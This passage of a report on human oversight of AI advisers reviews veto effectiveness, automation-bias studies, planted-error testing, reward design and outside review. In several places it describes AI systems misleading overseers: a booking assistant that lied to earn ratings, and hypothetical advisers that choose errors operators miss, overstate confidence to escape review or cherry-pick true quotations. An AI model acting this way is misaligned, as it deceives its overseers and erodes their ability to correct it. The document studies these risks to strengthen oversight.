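| Dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding agent | Nobody | Planted by the company | The command itself | Seconds | In 13.6% of tests |
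| Booking assistant with simulated users | Nobody, though it earned better ratings | Learned | Nothing about the booking | Not modelled | No |
| Xu and Dean's decision aid (model) | The owner | Learned | Some facts of the case | Not modelled | No, under full control |
| Scouting robot (simulation) | The robot and its partner | Planned from a model of trust | A rough estimate of the danger | Not modelled | No, the robot planned around refusals |

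In every real case the operator could refuse or take over, but often lacked the knowledge or attention to use that power well. Gaube and colleagues say that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. The cases failed on different requirements. Doctors using Practice Fusion lacked the information, Anthropic's testers usually approved a dangerous command shown on their screens, and the crew of Flight 447 heard the stall warning without recognising the stall.

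The harm also took different forms. One misunderstanding destroyed an aircraft, whereas the opioid alert did harm through small changes in many doctors' prescribing. Slowing decisions down may suit a clinic but be dangerous in a cockpit. Statistical review can expose a sponsored alert but can't help a driver already in fog.

Where the steering comes from also matters, because an owner or a training process can adapt when people start checking, as happened with the booking assistant when researchers filtered out its lies.

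### Why a veto is not an independent second barrier

A hypothetical adviser errs in 100 of 10,000 cases. An operator who catches 90% of those errors leaves 10 cases wrong. An operator who sees only the adviser's display and catches 20% leaves 80 wrong. Both have the same veto, but the second operator adds little to the adviser's reliability.

An operator who is right 90% of the time when working alone may catch fewer than 90% of the adviser's errors, because cases that are hard for the adviser are often hard for the operator too. In those cases, bad advice can also make the operator more likely to err.

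Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) give an idea of the size of both effects in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI systems, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

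Another group of raters saw up to three possible answers from the model, each with a short reason. On the items the model got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. With the help, the human and the model were both wrong on about 28% of all items. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, because people did better on the items the model got right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the drop in accuracy on the items the model got wrong.

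Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the difference. They also assessed the model on separate answers, not on the advice each rater saw. Still, the pattern extended to a task close to real oversight, where people correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help and 81.2% with it.

A system could lower the catch rate further by deliberately making the errors its operator is most likely to miss. If an operator catches 90% of most kinds of error but only 20% of one kind, a system that benefits from uncaught errors will do best by making that kind.

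### Independent information

In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, volunteers decided whether to land a probe on Mars, and in one version the AI advising them was right just 60% of the time. Volunteers who first saw the context (the weather, satellite positions and entry angle) were better at spotting the AI's errors, but they still accepted roughly 40% of its wrong verdicts and reported more effort and mental demand.

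It can also help to pass on the adviser's evidence without its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by AI, with help from an AI fact-checker. On sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, they compared raters who saw only its search results and quotations with raters who had no help:

- When the fact-checker's own verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.
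- When its verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance.

Raters who also saw the verdict and the reasoning did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence alone no longer helped, and the full output with confidence scores made raters less accurate than they were without help.

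This evidence was not fully independent, because the fact-checker had chosen it. The quotations were genuine, but a system with something to gain could select true quotations that all favour one side.

Expertise is another source of independent information. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of a set of scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% with or without the false mark. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, and in the earlier mammogram experiment, wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists.

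Independent information about the crucial fact would have helped most where the operator had none. A second type of sensor could have provided it for Tesla drivers, and a confirmation sent directly by the airline would have exposed the failed bookings. The angle-of-attack display that BEA suggested might have helped the crew of Flight 447. Doctors using Practice Fusion already had medical evidence, but they also needed the sponsor's name.

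### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation can't anchor on it, but evidence that this improves decisions is mixed. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and eleven saw it from the start. The table shows their accuracy on the findings where experts were least likely to disagree.

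| | Decided first | Saw the AI from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | 66% | 62% |
| AI right | 94% | 96% |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. Deciding before seeing the AI's output took no measurable extra time, but the radiologists who did so changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses afterward. They may have resisted bad advice mainly because they made little use of any advice.

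In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 doctors and found no significant difference in overall scores whether the AI went first (85%) or the doctor did (82%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors did better when the AI went first. The trial did not test how well doctors caught bad advice. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the system, and its supposedly independent opinion seems to have drawn on them. A second opinion that copies the first can confirm a mistake, so the adviser should also commit to an answer before it sees the operator's.

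Other results are less encouraging. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five doctors who made their own judgment before using the AI ended up agreeing with it more closely than six who used it throughout. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three measures designed to make people think harder failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of becoming violent. It also reports that no known study has tested such measures against manipulative designs in longer conversations with AI. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

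Having operators make their own judgment before they see the system's advice leaves a record, which may be a better reason for doing it than any gain in accuracy. It is practical for a radiologist or for a pilot choosing where to divert, but a pilot in a stall has no time for it. A doctor could write a treatment plan before opening a sponsored menu.

### Planted wrong advice

The catch rates of 90% and 20% in the example were invented. An organisation can measure its own rates by planting errors, as Anthropic did for its coding agent. Twenty are enough to tell a 90% catch rate from a 20% one, and with a hundred the organisation could measure a 90% rate to within about six percentage points.

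*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that operators who miss an error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Planted errors might also keep people alert, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

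The main practical difficulty is removing a planted error before it hurts anyone, so simulators and training cases are safer than real flights and patients. Employees may object to the surveillance, and if their pay depends on the results, they may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of looking for real ones. The test also has to leave out some needed warnings, because false alerts alone wouldn't show how operators respond when no warning appears.

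The same method can test the adviser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests asking an agent to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted, to see whether it admits that it can't. Asking for a booking that was certain to fail would also have exposed the booking assistant, unless it had recognised the test.

### Rewards that do not depend on acceptance

Wen and colleagues' experiment and the scouting robot's trust-seeking bonus both rewarded advisers for being followed. An adviser has less reason to mislead if it is rewarded for being right instead, but then someone has to find out what was right.

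Acceptance can also influence a system's development without being part of its training reward. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that developers often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. It recommends checking approvals against independent measures of oversight quality before using them in training. For example, a developer could discard approvals from users who had just missed a planted error.

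People's incentives need the same treatment. An overseer shouldn't gain from approving the output or have to meet a quota for cases processed. Better rewards of this kind would have helped with the booking assistant and might help with coding agents. They would not have fixed the opioid alert, because its software did not learn from rewards. Practice Fusion would have had to give up the contract, and a company that profits from steering is unlikely to do that without outside pressure.

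### Outside review and records of overrides

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers, such as a radiologist who fixes a report, correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. A real-time overseer who notices a problem can pass it on to the others.

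The opioid alert needed the systemic and compliance layers. Reviewers might also have caught the rule that silenced Flight 447's stall warning at low measured speeds before the system was certified. But outside review is expensive and too slow to correct a single urgent decision.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down each person's role revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. This shows that the template can find gaps on paper, but not that filling them prevents harm. Reviewers also need their own access to information and secure funding, which prosecutors say Practice Fusion's first oversight organisation lacked.

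Reviewers need records that link the advice, the operator's decision and the outcome to judge a veto. They can learn little from agreement rates alone, as the Spanish police figures showed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a plan to measure how often readers of chest X-rays agree with an AI in ten sessions over three months. With about 18 X-rays per session, the study should be able to detect a moderate change in agreement. Reviewers would also need to know which readings were correct to interpret that change.

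Records could also help detect learned steering. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which might mean it has adapted to weak oversight. But such records can also teach a system to steer people, as in Xu and Dean's model, so organisations should keep them out of the adviser's training data and away from its sales staff.

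### Automatic limits

An automatic limit blocks certain outcomes whatever the adviser recommends or the operator accepts. It can work when operators have no time to think or have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's automated check, for example, caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Gaube and colleagues think real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails built in before deployment.

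An automatic limit depends on reliable information as much as a person does. Flight 447 lost its automatic stall protection when the computers rejected the speed data, and the 737 MAX crashes involved false readings from a single sensor.

Limits can also be too rigid. Prescribing software could refuse to suggest extended-release opioids for patients who had never taken opioids, in line with the CDC guideline. Such a rule would have removed part of the opioid alert's commercial value, but someone other than the sponsor would have to write it, and doctors would need a way to request an exception. In Katy, Texas, a cap on the car's speed could have reduced the force of the crash after the driver overrode the software.

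### When people make good advice worse

All of these safeguards except automatic limits and better rewards rely on people to improve on the adviser's recommendations. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that the more important question now is what happens when the AI is right and the person disagrees. It suggests that people override good advice because they want to contribute, underestimate how accurate AI is, and trust human judgment more.

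The evidence on average accuracy supports this concern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

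It did reappear in newer research on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and results varied widely between experiments.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more favourable example for the veto. The researchers gave 228 critical care physicians difficult invented cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table compares their results with those of several other studies, including two image and text tasks from the 2024 meta-analysis.

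| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Choose the best sepsis treatment | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnose patients, AI first (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Safety tasks (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The sepsis physicians often improved poor advice by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one instead of rejecting it. A log that recorded only whether they accepted the advice would not have shown this. Their improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, but they did far better than they would have by always following the AI.

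Wrongful overrides can easily cancel the benefit of a veto when the adviser is very accurate. Suppose again that the adviser errs in 1% of cases and the operator catches 90% of the errors, but also replaces 2% of its good advice with something worse. The final error rate is then about 2.1%, roughly twice that of the adviser alone. For the veto to reduce errors, the operator would have to spoil less than about 0.9% of the good advice, or less than about 0.2% if they caught only 20% of the errors. The veto is easier to justify if it prevents much worse harm than it causes. If an uncaught error does ten times as much damage as a wrongful override, the operator who catches 90% of the errors can spoil up to about 9% of the good advice before the veto does more harm than good.

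One alternative is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the other cases to people. Jain and colleagues used this approach to raise fact-checking accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for unaided people. The approach has not worked as well across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human and AI answers, and even the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 points worse than the more accurate source alone.

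These studies measured accuracy with advisers that had no separate aim. If the adviser gains from a particular decision, removing the human veto gives the adviser's owner that decision. If people see only the uncertain cases, the system could also avoid review by reporting high confidence. Reviewers could check for this by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases.
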